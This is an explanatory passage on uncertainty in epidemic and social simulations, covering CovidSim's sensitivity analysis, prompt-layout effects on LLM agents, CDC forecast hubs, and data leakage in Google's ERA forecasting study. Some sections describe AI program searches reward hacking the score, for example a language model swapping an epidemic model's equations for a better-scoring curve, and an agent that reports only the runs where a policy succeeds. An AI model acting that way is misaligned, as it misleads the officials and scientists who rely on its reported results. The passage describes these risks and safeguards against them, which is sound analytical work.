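Edeling and colleagues, who had reproduced Report 9's figures on Microsoft's cloud service, spent most of their study on a sensitivity analysis of the program's public version. The Royal Society's pandemic modelling initiative commissioned the work.

CovidSim takes 940 input values, counting every entry in a list separately. Many, such as the vaccine settings, have no effect in a COVID-19 run. With advice from the Imperial team, the researchers chose to vary 60 inputs describing the disease, the interventions and the geography of contacts. After three exploratory rounds, they kept the 19 that the sampling method had picked out at least once for closer study. They treated every value within an input's range as equally likely. Edeling and Crommelin say in the magazine ERCIM News that the inputs varied within 20% of their baseline values, but the published average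 spread implies wider ranges for at least some of them.

Testing every combination of just three values for each of the 19 inputs would take $3^{19}$ runs, more than a billion. The researchers instead used an adaptive method, which starts with one run at central values and builds a simple formula that approximates the program's output. It then changes particular inputs and compares the results with the formula's predictions. It adds more runs for the inputs where the predictions were least accurate, and few for the others. With this method, 3,000 runs on a supercomputer were enough for each scenario.

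Both scenarios came from Report 9 and combined case isolation, household quarantine, general distancing and closures. Distancing and closures switched on when weekly intensive care admissions passed one threshold, and off when they fell below another.

| | Stricter scenario | Looser scenario |
|---|---|---|
| $R_0$ | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Weekly intensive-care cases that switch measures on / off | 60 / 15 | 400 / 300 |
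| Average spread of inputs (standard deviation ÷ mean) | 20% | 20% |
| Average spread of predicted deaths | 61% | 39% |
| Magnification | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Variance due to the three most influential inputs | About 50% | About 67% |

CovidSim therefore magnified the uncertainty in its inputs two or three times. Real epidemics are sensitive too, so this is not a fault in the program. In the example of unchecked growth, a 1% error in a doubling time of four days changes the count on day 60 by about 10%. The magnification is, however, a reason to be wary of single runs. For the stricter scenario, Report 9 had projected 8,700 deaths. The average across the new runs was almost double that, and the unlikely worst cases were five or six times Report 9's projection.

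The three most influential inputs in CovidSim were the effectiveness of social distancing, the delay before case isolation began, and the latent period, which is the time between catching the disease and becoming infectious. The latent period mattered most at the start and only briefly. Over the whole run, the inputs describing interventions and behaviour mattered more than those describing geography, although the detailed geography accounts for much of the model's complexity. Interactions between inputs accounted for no more than about 20% of the variance.

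Edeling and colleagues also compared the range of predictions with recorded UK deaths. Neither scenario matched them well. Predictions for the stricter scenario were clearly too low, and in both scenarios the epidemic initially grew too slowly, another sign that it had begun earlier than Report 9 assumed. Edeling and colleagues note that the Imperial team never claimed these settings would match deaths in the following months.

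The poor match shows why a wide range of results can still be too narrow. Three kinds of uncertainty affect a simulation:

- Parameter uncertainty concerns the values of the inputs, such as how long people in the small city stay infectious.
- Structural uncertainty concerns the equations and mechanisms. The small city model cannot represent fading immunity, for example, whatever the values of $\beta$ and $D$.
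- Scenario uncertainty concerns the conditions under which the model runs, such as when a government acts. Edeling and colleagues put $R_0$ here too, because Report 9 gave separate results for each value.

The 3,000 runs explored only parameter uncertainty. The two scenarios covered a little of the scenario uncertainty, and the researchers could not change the program's structure.

The researchers advised modellers to give officials a distribution of outcomes. A single run of the looser scenario reached 50,000 deaths after about 600 days, but with reasonable uncertainty in the inputs, the model could reach that number in under 200 days. A single run can also show hospitals staying just within capacity even though many runs together show a considerable chance that they will exceed it. Before using CovidSim for quantitative predictions, the researchers would either tune the scenario to the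 data or measure the uncertainty in it. They suggested building a fast approximation of the program and using recorded deaths to narrow the ranges of its most influential inputs, which would also deal with combinations of inputs that the data rule out. Edeling and Crommelin add that these problems are not an argument against modelling.

### When wording is an input

A language-model population has inputs that aren't listed in any parameter file. Someone must choose the model, describe each simulated person, decide what each one remembers, and format all of this as text. Choices that add no information can matter as much as the added paragraph described earlier, which contained new information and changed the simulated mayor's decisions.

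Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, created 252 defensible versions of one simulated survey by combining nine models, a few settings for each, three amounts of personal detail and three ways of presenting the questionnaire. The versions differed substantially in how well they matched 85 real respondents, and those that did well on one measure often did badly on another. Cummins then re-ran part of a published study in 66 ways. The correlation between the simulated and human patterns of answers ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, so a researcher could have reported that the simulation failed or that it succeeded, depending on the version chosen.

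Simulated survey respondents answer alone, but agents in a simulated society read each other's answers. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, May 2026) tests whether small changes grow or fade as agents interact. The same team published a fuller study, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, in October 2026.

Their first simulation was a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each of ten rounds, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. The researchers told each agent to maximise its long-term payoff, look for exploitable patterns in its opponent's play and stay competitive. They wrote these instructions as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table, and ran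 each version 30 times.

When two copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 played each other, they cooperated in 98% of rounds with the paragraph and 23% with the bulleted list. The May paper gives the gap as 76 percentage points and the October paper as 75.2. In DeepSeek V3.2 the same change made a difference of about one point. The October study also had each model play against four simple programs, such as one that always defects and one that copies its opponent's last move:

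| Model | Change in cooperation against simple programs (points) | Change when two copies play each other (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 27.1 | 75.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.5 | 77.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.0 | 35.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.1 | 1.3 |

Interaction magnified the effect in three models and shrank it in the fourth. Testing agents one by one would therefore not have shown how sensitive the simulated society was. Switching between the paragraph and the table changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by 59 points on average against the simple programs, but by only about one point when two copies played each other.

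The layout must have mattered, though the direction of its effect would have been hard to predict. The paragraph and the list also differ slightly in wording. The paragraph opens by calling the agent "a strategic participant", while the list ends with a separate line, "Stay strategic and competitive". But the table contains the same line, and two copies of GPT-5.2 cooperated about as often with the table as with the paragraph.

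The second simulation was a social network of 100 agents with fixed opinions on whether governments should regulate advanced AI more strictly. Over 15 rounds, agents could post, repost, reply or stay silent, and the researchers measured the share of interactions that were between agents who agreed. In the May paper, this share was 46% for GPT-5.2 agents when the starting network had little clustering by opinion, so most interactions were between agents who disagreed. With slightly more clustering, the share rose to 54%. A change like this is informative because clustering could plausibly have the same effect among people.

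Layout affected this simulation too. In the October study, when the GPT-5.2 agents' profiles were rewritten from bullets to prose, the agents chose the same action 99.7% of the time but the same target only 55% of the time. With prose profiles, they interacted more with agents on the other side of the divide, and the resulting network was less clustered by opinion.

The two papers' results differ on some of the smaller choices. In the May paper, showing GPT-5.2 agents ten posts instead of five strengthened the echo chamber, while making agents active more often had no significant effect. In the October paper, the activity level had a significant effect and the number of posts did not. The later study used a different statistical procedure, but the effect sizes also changed, so the results of one robustness study may not hold in another.

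### Auditing a simulated society

Ye and colleagues propose a scheme called TRAILS, which sorts the choices to test by level of design. Agent-level choices include the language model, each agent's personality and the length of its memory. Interaction-level choices include who acts when and what others can see. System-level choices include the size of the population and the shape of the network. A separate group covers representation, meaning different ways of presenting the same information, such as bullets or prose.

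Stronger claims need more testing. A researcher who uses a simulation to suggest hypotheses need only show that the result does not depend on a single prompt, random seed or model. A claim about why something happens needs tests that vary the agents, the interaction rules and the environment. Claims about policy need the most testing, especially in fields such as public health and in loosely structured simulations, where more can vary.

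To audit a claim, the researcher first writes it down, along with what would count as preserving it, before anyone sees the results. The researcher then separates changes that should matter, such as clustering in the network, from those that shouldn't, such as the use of bullet points. A claim that survives all the tests is robust. One that holds only under some relevant conditions is limited in scope, and one that fails when an irrelevant choice changes is "implementation-sensitive". The audit can also be inconclusive. By these definitions, the claim that GPT-5.2 agents cooperate stably is implementation-sensitive.

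One objection to testing every assumption is that it takes too much computation. At the usual settings, one run of the social network involves about 450 decisions by language models, so 30 runs involve about 13,500. TRAILS has 13 categories of choice, and testing two options in each, in every combination, would need about 110 million decisions for one language model. Ye and colleagues reply that researchers can concentrate on the choices most likely to affect their claim, and should report what they left untested.

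Their own experiments save money by varying one choice at a time. For example, they kept the paragraph description while changing how the game's history appeared, and found only small effects on GPT-5.2. Nobody knows whether that change would affect agents with a bulleted description more. Saltelli and colleagues' criticism of conventional models applies here too. A modest random sample of combinations, like the one in the CovidSim study, would be affordable and would reveal at least the larger interactions.

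### A stable model can be wrong

The bulleted list hardly changed DeepSeek V3.2's behaviour when two copies played each other, but this doesn't show whether people would cooperate as often as the model did. Ye and colleagues accept that agreement with human behaviour needs separate evidence. Li and Tao (2026) warn in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* that a simulation can be internally consistent and still mislead people about the real world.

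Sometimes a model's answers stay the same when they should change. Cummins describes an experiment in which researchers reworded moral dilemmas so that they looked much the same but meant something different. People changed their judgements, but the language models rated both versions almost identically. A test that rewarded stable answers would have scored the models higher than the people.

Conventional models have the same weakness, because a sensitivity analysis covers only what the model includes. If the small city model leaves out people's spontaneous caution, caution has no Sobol index, however strongly it would affect a real epidemic. Sensitivity analysis can show that a conclusion is fragile, but a stable conclusion still needs testing against real-world data.

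### Searching for the conditions in which a policy fails

Officials often have to choose a policy before anyone can narrow the ranges. In robust decision making, a method associated with the RAND Corporation, analysts run several policies through a large number of plausible futures and search the results for the conditions in which each policy fails. They can then improve the policy or add a fallback and run the test again. The usual approach is to agree on the most likely future and look for the best policy in it. Robust decision making doesn't require analysts to agree on how likely each future is, whereas Sobol indices require a probability distribution for every input.

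In the small city, halving contacts prevents an epidemic only if $R_0$ is below 2. If people make only four-fifths of the intended cut, the limit falls to about 1.67. The policy therefore fails when the disease is fairly infectious and compliance is weak. Officials can discuss the policy without an exact value of $R_0$ by asking whether that combination is plausible and what they would do if it arose.

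*Reopening California* (Nascimento de Lima, Lempert and colleagues, 2021) applied the method to 78 strategies for lifting COVID-19 restrictions. It found that some sensible-looking plans led to both unnecessary deaths and unnecessary days of restrictions. Plans that reopened at a fixed number of cases could do worse than plans whose threshold changed over time.

There may be no single best policy. *Uncertainty quantification and sensitivity analysis of COVID-19 exit strategies* compared four ways out of lockdown. Contact tracing had the best chance of keeping peak intensive-care demand within the 109 beds available per million people. But it was also more likely than two of the other strategies to produce a peak above 400 per million, so a cautious government might reasonably prefer one of those two. The sensitivity analysis also suggested how to improve tracing, since the time it took mattered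 more than the chance of tracing each exposed person.

AI agents could make this kind of search routine. Much of the work is setting up runs, tracking them and summarising the output, and agents using the Epydemix framework already do this for small comparisons of policies. An agent could also write several versions of a model, such as with and without fading immunity, to explore some of the structural uncertainty that the CovidSim study could not. For a language-model population, it could reword each description dozens of times. However, an agent would not make a slow program run faster, and a search can only find failures within the ranges and mechanisms it includes.

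Making simulations easier to run also makes it easier to choose a convenient answer. An agent asked to show that a policy works could try hundreds of defensible settings and report only the one in which the policy succeeds, much as a researcher could have picked among Cummins's 66 versions. A government can guard against this by fixing the ranges and the definition of failure before the runs begin, and by requiring the agent to keep every run, including those in which the policy failed.

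## Scoring forecasts against outcomes the model has not seen

Anyone who tries enough programs will find one that fits past data by luck. Suppose 2,000 worthless programs predict at random whether hospital admissions will rise or fall in each of six weeks. On average, about 31 of them will get all six weeks right, and those 31 will do no better than chance in the seventh. An AI agent can write 2,000 programs in a single search, so a fair test of the program it selects needs outcomes that were not used to choose it.

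In a held-out test, the modeller fits the model to part of the data and scores it on the rest. For epidemics this works badly if the modeller picks the held-out weeks at random, because a model fitted to weeks 9 and 11 can fill in week 10 by interpolating between them. A rolling test avoids this by keeping the data in order. The modeller fits the model to data up to week 20, for example, scores its forecasts for the next few weeks, then moves the cutoff forward and repeats. Both tests use events that have already happened, so they rely on the modeller to keep later information out. In a prospective test, forecasters submit their forecasts before anyone knows the outcome.

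### The forecast hubs

The American forecast hubs, which the CDC coordinates, are the largest prospective tests of epidemic models. The influenza hub, FluSight, has run for more than a decade, and newer hubs cover COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV). Every week, teams from universities, companies and government submit forecasts in a standard format, and each hub later scores them against the reported figures.

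In the 2024–25 season, the COVID-19 hub asked teams to forecast new hospital admissions in 52 states and territories for the current week and the next three. Each forecast consisted of 23 quantiles. If a team's 10% quantile is 80, the team sees a 10% chance of 80 admissions or fewer. The hub also combines the submissions into an ensemble, which tends to beat its members when their errors differ. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* found that no single type of model consistently did best, while the CDC's ensemble ranked among the top. A new method therefore has to beat the ensemble to attract much attention.

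### The weighted interval score

The hubs score forecasts with the weighted interval score, or WIS, for which lower is better. It rewards forecasts that are close to the outcome and honest about their uncertainty. The 23 quantiles give a median and 11 intervals around it. For an interval from $l$ to $u$ that should contain the outcome $y$ with probability $1 - \alpha$, the interval score is

$$IS_\alpha = (u - l) + \frac{2}{\alpha} \times (\text{distance by which } y \text{ falls outside the interval})$$

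The WIS combines the scores of all $K$ intervals with the error of the median, $m$:

$$WIS = \frac{1}{K + \frac{1}{2}}\left(\frac{1}{2}|y - m| + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\alpha_k}{2}\, IS_{\alpha_k}\right)$$

Suppose two forecasts each have a median of 100 admissions and a single 80% interval, so $\alpha = 0.2$ and $K = 1$. The cautious forecast's interval is 80 to 130, the confident forecast's is 95 to 105, and 110 people are admitted. The cautious interval contains the outcome, so its interval score is its width, 50. Multiplying that by $\alpha/2$ gives 5, adding half the median's error brings the total to 10, and dividing by 1.5 gives a WIS of 6.7. The confident interval is 10 wide but misses by 5, which adds a penalty of $10 \times 5 = 50$, so its interval score is 60 and the forecast's WIS is 7.3.

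| Admissions | WIS of cautious forecast | WIS of confident forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 102 | 4.0 | 1.3 |
| 110 | 6.7 | 7.3 |
| 150 | 33.3 | 47.3 |

If a forecaster puts all 23 quantiles on one number, the WIS equals the size of the error. A mean WIS of 26 is therefore about as bad as forecasting a single number each time and missing by 26 admissions on average.

Rankings can depend on how the scores are averaged. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026) describes InfluPaint, which adapts an image-generating technique to influenza. In FluSight's 2023–24 season, it ranked 24th of 27 models on mean weighted interval score (WIS), and its 90% intervals contained the outcome only 72% of the time. The next season, it ranked first of 36 on mean WIS but 11th on relative WIS, which compares each model's scores with those of its competitors. The developers had improved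 the program between seasons, but such a large change in rank is also a reason not to judge a method by one season.

### How ERA searched for a forecasting program

Google's Empirical Research Assistance system, or ERA, writes programs to maximise a score. Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025), in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, tested it on six scientific tasks, one of which was to forecast COVID-19 admissions for the hub. The paper appeared in *Nature* in 2026. The search works like this:

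1. The researchers give a language model a description of the task, the scoring rule and the data. They can add a research idea, such as a short description of an existing forecasting method.
2. The language model writes a program. ERA runs it in an isolated environment and scores its output.
3. ERA chooses a program to improve from all those written so far. It picks the one with the highest value of $r + c\,\frac{1}{n}\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1 + V}$, explained below.
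4. The language model sees the chosen program and its score, and writes a changed version. ERA runs and scores the new version and records it as a "child" of the old one.
5. ERA repeats steps 3 and 4, then returns the program with the best score.

In the formula, $r$ is high for programs that rank well among the $n$ written so far. $V$ counts the program and all its descendants, $N$ is the sum of $V$ over all programs, and the researchers set the constant $c$ to 1. The second term is a bonus for programs that ERA has rarely built on, which lets the search return to an old program when a promising line of changes stops producing improvements.

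For COVID-19, each search covered 2,000 programs. In a rolling test through the 2024–25 season, ERA chose a program by its score on the previous six weeks, then ran it to forecast weeks whose data the search had not used. The forecasts had a mean WIS of 25.9, an 11% improvement on the CDC ensemble's 29.1.

Aygün and colleagues also reported that 14 programs beat the ensemble, and that ten of these programs combined two existing methods. This claim is weaker, because the comparison covered only three weekly rounds of forecasts in April 2025 and the researchers had tried dozens of programs. In the journal's *Peer Review File* (2026), a referee asked why the ensemble had done better than ERA's main model over those same weeks.

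Another comparison in the paper tests ERA's search. On an influenza task, ERA needed only 128 programs to beat the best of 1,000 independent attempts, with all five language models tested. But these scores come from the same weeks that ERA used to choose its winner, so they show that ERA is good at improving a score, not how well the winners would forecast new weeks.

### The data had changed

Hospitals report late and correct their mistakes, so the admissions figure for a given week can change for months. Suppose a state's hospitals admitted 100 people in one week but had reported only 60 of them by the hub's deadline. The hub's teams would have started their forecasts from 60, while a program tested after the season would start from the revised figure of 100.

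Aygün and colleagues tested ERA using the figures available on 1 May 2025 for the whole season. They said in their methods section that they ignored any differences between these figures and those available on each forecast date. This is data leakage and gave ERA an advantage, even though the rolling test never showed a program data for any week after the forecast date.

Bracher and Funk worked out how much the leak mattered in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts* (August 2026). They obtained the forecasts from Google's researchers and sorted them by how much the last figure available at the time of forecasting later changed. In the table, a ratio below 1 means ERA did better than the ensemble.

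| Later revision to the last available figure | Share of forecasts | ERA's mean WIS ÷ ensemble's |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or less | 20% | 1.00 |
| 1% to 5% | 21% | 0.92 |
| 5% to 10% | 20% | 0.95 |
| 10% to 25% | 22% | 0.90 |
| More than 25% | 18% | 0.69 |

ERA's advantage disappeared where the figures had barely changed and was largest where they had changed most. Sorting by the number of admissions added or removed gave a similar pattern, with a ratio of 1.01 for revisions of at most one admission and 0.81 for revisions of more than 25. The nine forecasts with the largest revisions, of 1,430 in total, accounted for 20% of ERA's total advantage. In those nine cases, ERA's mean WIS was 88 and the ensemble's was 189. The forecasts dated 28 December 2024, when holidays had disrupted reporting, accounted for 28% of the advantage.

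Bracher and Funk conclude that the leak explains virtually the entire gain. Their evidence is strong but indirect. Weeks with unreliable reporting may also be hard to forecast for other reasons, and a better model could gain most in those weeks. The values in the middle rows of the table also don't fall steadily. Bracher and Funk did not run the direct test, which would be to rerun ERA with the figures that were available each week. Still, a real improvement of 11% should have shown up in the fifth of forecasts with almost no revision, where ERA and the ensemble performed equally well. Bracher and Funk consider it impressive that ERA matched the ensemble.

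The peer reviewers at *Nature* did not catch the leak. None of them mentioned data revisions in their reports, although one, who knew the forecasting field, asked to see the forecasts plotted where ERA's advantage was greatest. In plots of this kind in the published supplement, the ensemble's forecasts often started from a different level than the final data, which later gave Bracher and Funk one of their clues. The week the first version of the paper appeared, a forecaster who had submitted to the COVID-19 hub during the pandemic warned in a blog post, *Single-cell analysis and infectious disease forecasting* (2025), that models with strong historical results had failed in real time, partly because of late and corrected reports.

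Someone running a retrospective test can avoid the problem by using vintage data, which are snapshots of the figures as they stood on each forecast date. Archives of such snapshots exist for COVID-19, and economists have long had the same problem with revised national accounts. Bracher and Funk say that retrospective studies based on the hubs still regularly fail to reconstruct the data properly, and that many mention this failure only as a limitation.

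Revisions can also affect the outcome being forecast. *Collaborative estimation and evaluation of SARS-CoV-2 variant nowcasting in the United States* (2026) describes a hub that estimates the current mix of coronavirus variants. Scientists sometimes reclassify the variants between the forecast and the scoring, so the hub needs a rule for which classification counts. Knowing how much late data distorted the advice officials received is also useful for policy. *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026) compares the weekly reports sent to public health agencies in winter 2025 with an analysis of the season's complete data and concludes that the real-time work performed reasonably well.

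### The live test of 2025–26

Google then began submitting forecasts from a revised system to the influenza hub in November 2025, and it also joined the COVID-19 and RSV hubs. The revised system combined several machine-written programs into an ensemble instead of choosing one. Because the forecasts were due before the outcomes existed, neither the language model nor the programs could have had access to later revisions.

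Martinson and colleagues report that this ensemble consistently matched or beat the CDC's hub ensembles for all three diseases, including RSV, which had little past data to learn from. Bracher and Funk say it topped the leaderboard for all three. Google Research (2026) was slightly more cautious in April, placing the system "at or near the top" for influenza and COVID-19. For RSV, which had no public leaderboard, it relied on internal analysis.

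Nicholas Reich, who runs the two public leaderboards, is a consultant on Google's project and a co-author of the paper by Martinson and colleagues. This is less of a concern because outsiders don't have to rely on him for the scores. The CDC's public forecast page, *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026*, lists Google's model among the contributors, and other groups can score the same submissions. Delphi, a forecasting group at Carnegie Mellon University, includes Google's COVID-19 ensemble in its own comparison, *Recent scores* (2026).

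The live season is good evidence that a search over machine-written programs can forecast as well as the best human teams combined. It doesn't confirm the 11% improvement reported for the previous season, because the system had changed and the relative performance of models varies from year to year. The leak meant that the retrospective test couldn't separate the effect of a better method from that of better data, but it didn't show that ERA was a poor forecaster. Together, the two seasons are a strong argument for prospective testing. However, a government facing a new disease may not have a season to spare for it, and would have to rely on vintage data and whatever weeks of live forecasting it could get.

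### Good scores without good forecasts

A prospective test removes leakage, but a program can still earn a good score in a way that defeats the score's purpose, which AI researchers call reward hacking. One of the *Nature* referees pointed out that in some periods of the pandemic, a forecaster could do well by always predicting the same low number with a narrow interval. If a state has about five admissions a week all summer, a forecast of "four to six" scores very well until the next wave, which it fails to predict. A search guided only by the score may select such a program if the test weeks are quiet.

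A program can also improve its average score by concentrating on large states and busy weeks while forecasting badly elsewhere, because a 10% error on 1,000 admissions adds far more to the weighted interval score (WIS) than a 50% error on 10 admissions. Taking logarithms of the forecasts and outcomes before scoring makes the score depend on proportional errors, so the 50% error then adds about four times as much as the 10% error.

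Martinson and colleagues found in retrospective comparisons that optimising a log-scale score prevented reward hacking. They also added an automated judge that checks whether each program implements the scientific theory it is supposed to use. Without this check, the language model might replace an epidemic model's equations with a curve that scores better and still call the program an epidemic model.

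In their replies to the referees, Google's researchers accepted that reward hacking was a risk and named two other precautions. People should read the winning code, which takes much less time than writing it, and the search should never have access to the scores on the final test data. Both are sensible, but reading the code would not have exposed the leak in the COVID-19 study, because the fault was in the data given to the program.

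### When the language model already knows the outcome

Vintage data cannot stop a language model from recalling an outcome from its training data. The model could also write a program with the outcome hidden in it, such as one set to make a wave peak in the week when it actually did.

Google's researchers faced a similar problem in another of ERA's six tasks, a general forecasting benchmark. A referee wanted a comparison with newer competitors. The researchers declined to repeat the search with a newer Gemini model, partly because it might have been trained on the benchmark's test data or on published solutions.

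The simplest remedy is to ask only about events that happened after the language model's training data ends. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* did this with questions from forecasting competitions, and its system was nearly as accurate as the human competitors' combined forecast. But each new model needs new questions, and few suitable events may have happened since its training data ends. A country might have had one influenza season in that time and no pandemic.

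Another remedy is masking, or hiding the details that would let a language model recognise a past event. *WorldFork* tested a forecasting agent on 24 masked events using the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The agent's best version scored 0.205, but the researchers call the results pilot evidence and accept that masking only partly controls leakage. Masking also removes information that a forecaster would normally have.

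In *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs*, Le, Bui and colleagues (2026) present PolicyCast, a dataset of 1,260 laws, regulations and other policies on AI. For each policy, a language model receives only the text and records dated before the decision, then predicts whether the policy will pass, whom it will affect and who will gain or lose. The researchers tested predictions of passage on 99 bills, of which 38 passed. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of passed bills and the share of failed bills that the model predicted correctly. Random guessing would average 0.50.

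| Basis of the prediction | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Text of the bill | 0.80 |
| Only whether the bill is a US federal one | 0.86 |
| Text and earlier events | 0.89 |
| Combined answer from several agents | 0.96 |

The most impressive result is the least trustworthy, because the models behind it were trained after 64% of the bills and may have seen their outcomes. Le and colleagues acknowledge this and don't treat these scores as a fully controlled forecasting test. In the second row, a language model that read the bill did worse than a rule that considered only whether the bill was federal, which shows why it is useful to compare any forecaster with a crude rule.

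A record of dated events can also leak the outcome. When the researchers checked a sample of 320 earlier events, they found supporting quotations for 289, but 229 of those events cited analyses published after the date of the bill. An event may be correctly dated but appear in the record only because an analyst who knew the bill had passed picked it out as important. To prevent such leaks, both the events and the sources used to identify them would have to predate the decision.

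GPT-3.5, whose training data ended in September 2021, gave the best predictions of who would gain or lose from policies dated 2024 or later. Its training data could not have included those outcomes, so predicting them well evidently didn't require memorization. Few governments would want to rely on a model that old, but running one alongside a newer model would help show whether the newer one's advantage comes from memorized outcomes.

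### Forecasting skill and policy choices

The hubs test forecasts a few weeks ahead, and models that are accurate at that range may not be accurate over longer periods. In August 2025 the CDC published an outlook for the whole respiratory season. It expected the combined peak in hospital admissions for COVID-19, influenza and RSV to be within 20% of the previous season's. The CDC's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation* found that the peak was within this range but the individual diseases had not behaved as experts expected. The outlook could therefore have helped a hospital plan its total number of beds, but might have misled one ordering a drug for a particular disease.

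A longer record of accurate forecasts would still not show that a model can compare policies. Early in the small city's epidemic, the two versions that fit the same growth curve, with $R_0 = 2$ and $R_0 = 1.5$, make the same forecasts for the next four weeks, so they would earn the same WIS. But if the government halves contacts, infections stay level in the first version and shrink by about 5% a day in the second, where they are down by three-quarters after four weeks.

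Many good forecasting programs cannot predict the effect of a policy. The methods that appeared most often in ERA's successful combinations were one based on historical averages and one that extrapolates from the previous six weeks. Neither has an input for closing schools or restricting travel. If a government did either, the forecasts would change only after admissions began to change. Aygün and colleagues themselves distinguish between optimising predictions and reasoning about causes.

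A health department could reasonably use Google's ensemble to decide how many nurses to schedule next month. But to decide whether to close schools, it would need to know what would happen if they closed and if they stayed open, and the hubs will record only one of those outcomes.

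## Judging projections whose conditions never came true

Nobody can directly score a projection for a policy that the government never followed, and a warning that people heed may look false afterwards. Suppose 100 people in a city are infected, and modellers project that 800,000 will eventually catch the disease if nobody acts. The council halves contacts, which lowers the reproduction number from 2 to 1. About ten people a day then catch the disease, for a total of 600 new infections over two months. A critic says that alarmed residents would have halved their contacts without being told to, and the case counts fit that account as well as they fit the modellers'.

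Attaching probabilities to projections can make them harder to judge. Wood, Wit and colleagues (2024) point out in *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* that the British government's modelling committee called its results projections rather than predictions, but attached probabilities to them. Officials can act on such a probability only if they know how likely the world is to resemble the model.

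### The dispute over 510,000 deaths

Some critics of Report 9's best-known figure object that people would never have carried on as normal while hundreds of thousands died. Ferguson and colleagues had said this themselves, so the objection applies mainly to those who quoted the figure as a forecast.

Wood and colleagues make a more serious criticism, which is that the models behind British policy allowed for too little variation between people. Those who meet the most people, or catch infections most easily, tend to be infected first. Once they are immune, the disease spreads more slowly than it would if everyone were alike. To represent this, replace $S/N$ in the small model's equation for new infections with $(S/N)^\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is 1 if everyone is alike and rises with variation. The share of people who ever catch the disease, $z$, then solves

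$$z = 1 - \left[1 + (\lambda - 1)R_0 z\right]^{-1/(\lambda - 1)}$$

For the $R_0$ of 2.4 in Report 9, the results are these:

| Variation between people | Share ever infected | Share infected when the epidemic starts to shrink unaided |
|---|---|---|
| None ($\lambda = 1$) | 88% | 58% |
| By age only, as in most official British modelling ($\lambda \approx 1.2$) | 80% | 52% |
| One estimate for England and Scotland ($\lambda = 2.9$) | 44% | 26% |

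Report 9 projected that 81% of people would be infected. With 44% infected and the same death rate, about 260,000 people would die instead of roughly half a million. But the peak would only halve, so demand for intensive care would still be more than ten times the supply. The criticism therefore weakens the report's death estimate far more than its advice.

Data from 2020 could not directly show how much people vary. Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021), in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*, estimated that between 7.6% and 22.3% of people in each English region had been infected by 2 December. No region had reached even the lowest threshold in the table. The same study put $R_0$ at 2.8 and the initial death rate at 1.0% of those infected. Both are slightly higher than in Report 9 and would make the no-action toll larger. Ferguson co-wrote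 the study, but it drew on much more data than the team had in March.

### Scenarios closer to what happened

Report 9's suppression scenarios are closer to what Britain did, and they projected at most 39,000 deaths over two years. By the end of 2022, death certificates for about 212,000 people in the UK mentioned COVID-19. But the government never switched measures on and off at the model's intensive-care thresholds, so the gap reflects both the model's errors and the effects of a different policy.

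Sweden offers a better comparison, though for a different Imperial study. That study projected about 35,000 Swedish deaths in the first wave if the whole population practised social distancing without a full lockdown, the scenario Wood and colleagues consider closest to what Sweden did. Fewer than 6,000 people died. Accounting for variation between people might halve the projection, but it would still be about three times too high. Swedes may also have reduced their contacts by more than the scenario assumed, in which case the model may have been more accurate than the projection suggests.

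In December 2021, official modellers in Britain projected hospital occupancy for the Omicron variant without another lockdown, and that condition came true because the government did not impose one. Occupancy stayed well below even the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine's scenarios that were most optimistic about booster vaccines. A University of Warwick scenario came closer by assuming that Omicron was only a tenth as severe as the previous variant, and the lower part of its range included the actual outcome. Wood and colleagues say the committee's advice did not treat that scenario as credible. At least one model could therefore produce roughly the right answer, but the advice gave officials little reason to pay attention to it.

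### The 23,000 deaths

According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025), there would have been about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July 2020 if a mandatory lockdown had begun on or immediately after 16 March, a week earlier than it did.

The estimate comes from the model by Knock and colleagues, which adds age groups, care homes and hospital wards to equations like those of the small model. The researchers fitted it separately to each of England's seven health service regions, using deaths, hospital admissions, bed occupancy, swab tests and antibody surveys. They then changed the date of the lockdown:

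| Start of first lockdown | Deaths in England by 1 July 2020 | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| A week earlier | 25,600 | 15,900 to 38,400 |
| Actual date | 48,600 | |
| A week later | 132,800 | 91,900 to 180,700 |

Subtracting the first figure from the second gives 23,000. Given the range, the difference could be anywhere from about 10,000 to 33,000, and this covers only the uncertainty within the model. An effect of this size is expected because infections in the small city double every week. Starting the same measures a week earlier halves the number of people already infected at that point, and roughly halves the toll that follows.

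The Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees official statistics in the UK, wrote to the Inquiry in February 2026, objecting to the executive summary's statement that modelling had "established" what would have happened. It had also learned from Ferguson that the simulation changed the dates of both the lockdown and the voluntary measures announced on 16 March. In the simulation, the voluntary advice came on 9 March and the lockdown began on 16 March. The 23,000 is therefore the combined effect of both changes, although the Inquiry's wording implied that it was the effect of moving the lockdown alone.

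Connah, the Inquiry's secretary, replied on its behalf in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*. He accepted that "established" was too definitive and noted that the main report said an earlier lockdown "could have" had this effect. He wrote that the paper had not made clear that the voluntary measures were also moved earlier, and that the finding that an earlier lockdown would have saved many thousands of lives rested on all the evidence, not one model. That is a fair defence of the finding, but the number still doesn't measure what the lockdown itself would have achieved.

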